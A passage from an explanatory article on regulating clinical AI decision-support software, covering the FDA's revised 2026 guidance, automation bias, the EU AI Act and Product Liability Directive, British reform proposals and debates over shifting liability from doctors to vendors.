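4. It lets her "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

Software that reads mammograms or CT scans therefore remains a regulated device, however it presents its answer. For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it was trained on and how well it performed in tests. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are missing. For the man with chest pain, the output could note that nobody had entered his recent operations.

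Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its output independently. The agency cites automation bias as a reason. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may be exempt, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours is a device. The emergency department's chest-pain system would also be a device.

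#### One recommendation or several

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version with the current text on 29 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, exempt software previously had to offer a list of options. Critics complained that this forced developers to invent alternatives when guidelines supported one best course. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance within the same overall approach. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

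Under this policy, a program may suggest just one antibiotic, or give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate". Developers will have to decide what qualifies, at least at first. The policy lets software omit an alternative that it has wrongly ruled out, which is when the doctor most needs to see it. A 13 per cent chance of embolism is too high to call highly improbable, so a system with the estimates in the chest-pain example ought to show both diagnoses.

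The old requirement was not much of a safeguard, however, because a list lets doctors choose but gives them no reason to doubt its first item. Radiologists in Spitzer's study matched the AI's wrong first choice more often when they saw five diagnoses than when they saw one.

A more serious weakness of the fourth condition is that it concerns whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, not whether they do. The British clinicians deciding on antibiotics seldom opened the AI's explanation. The FDA mentions that some developers may need to test how people use their software, but it doesn't set a minimum rate at which clinicians should notice wrong advice.

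### Changes in Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act deals with over-reliance more directly. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover more of what a doctor needs than the FDA's test does, since a hospital that made overrides impractical could breach them. But a doctor who is aware of automation bias can still be subject to it, as Qazi's trained physicians were.

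The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, removes several of the obstacles that Lawton and colleagues describe. It treats software as a product, with or without hardware, and covers defects caused by updates under the manufacturer's control. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume the defect if the patient shows that it is likely. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

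Patients in the EU will therefore have a better chance of winning against a manufacturer, and less reason to sue only the doctor. But a wrong answer is not necessarily a defect. If a company accurately discloses that its software is right 90 per cent of the time, it can argue that users should have expected errors in the other 10 per cent of cases. Patients could still find it easier to sue the doctor over the ordinary mistakes of a good system.

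Britain has not made the same change. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took on a review of product liability in 2025. In June 2026, Arab48 reported that the Medical Protection Society had called on the government to treat AI systems as products under the 1987 Act. One of the society's examples is an AI that wrongly recommends a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin, causing a severe bleed. The society represents doctors accused of malpractice, so it has an interest in shifting blame away from them, but it reads the current law the same way as Lawton and colleagues do. The body that handles negligence claims against English hospitals is preparing guidance on liability for AI.

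### Real judgement or a signature

A rule that a clinician must make the final decision ensures that someone is responsible for it, but it can also protect the company that sold the software. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama in which the developer of a program that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause is easy to write, and it applies even if the doctor lacked the time or information to make the decision. Developers also have a commercial reason to leave the decision formally to clinicians because, according to Lawton and colleagues, software sold as support for clinicians reaches the market faster and more cheaply than software sold as a diagnostic tool.

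How much judgement a clinician's signature represents varies with the arrangement. Google's reviewing physicians approved nearly everything, the Shared CAIRE clinicians refused to sign without seeing the patient, and the German radiologists rejected about half of the safety net's alerts. All of these clinicians had the final say, so the formal rule can't explain why some used it much more than others. They differed in whether they had formed their own view of the patient, what they could check, and how hard it was to disagree.

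In November 2026, the American Medical Association called instead for laws that would shift liability away from physicians when an AI product harms a patient despite being used as intended. Vendors would be liable for the product's errors, as would hospitals that require staff to use it. This would be fairer to the junior doctor whose department told her to trust the chest-pain system, and it would give hospitals a reason to choose their software carefully.

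A complete shield from liability might go too far. If a doctor risks nothing by accepting the AI's answer but can still lose a lawsuit for overruling it, the law gives her another reason to accept it. A shield that covered reasonable decisions both to accept and to reject the AI's advice would not favour either choice.
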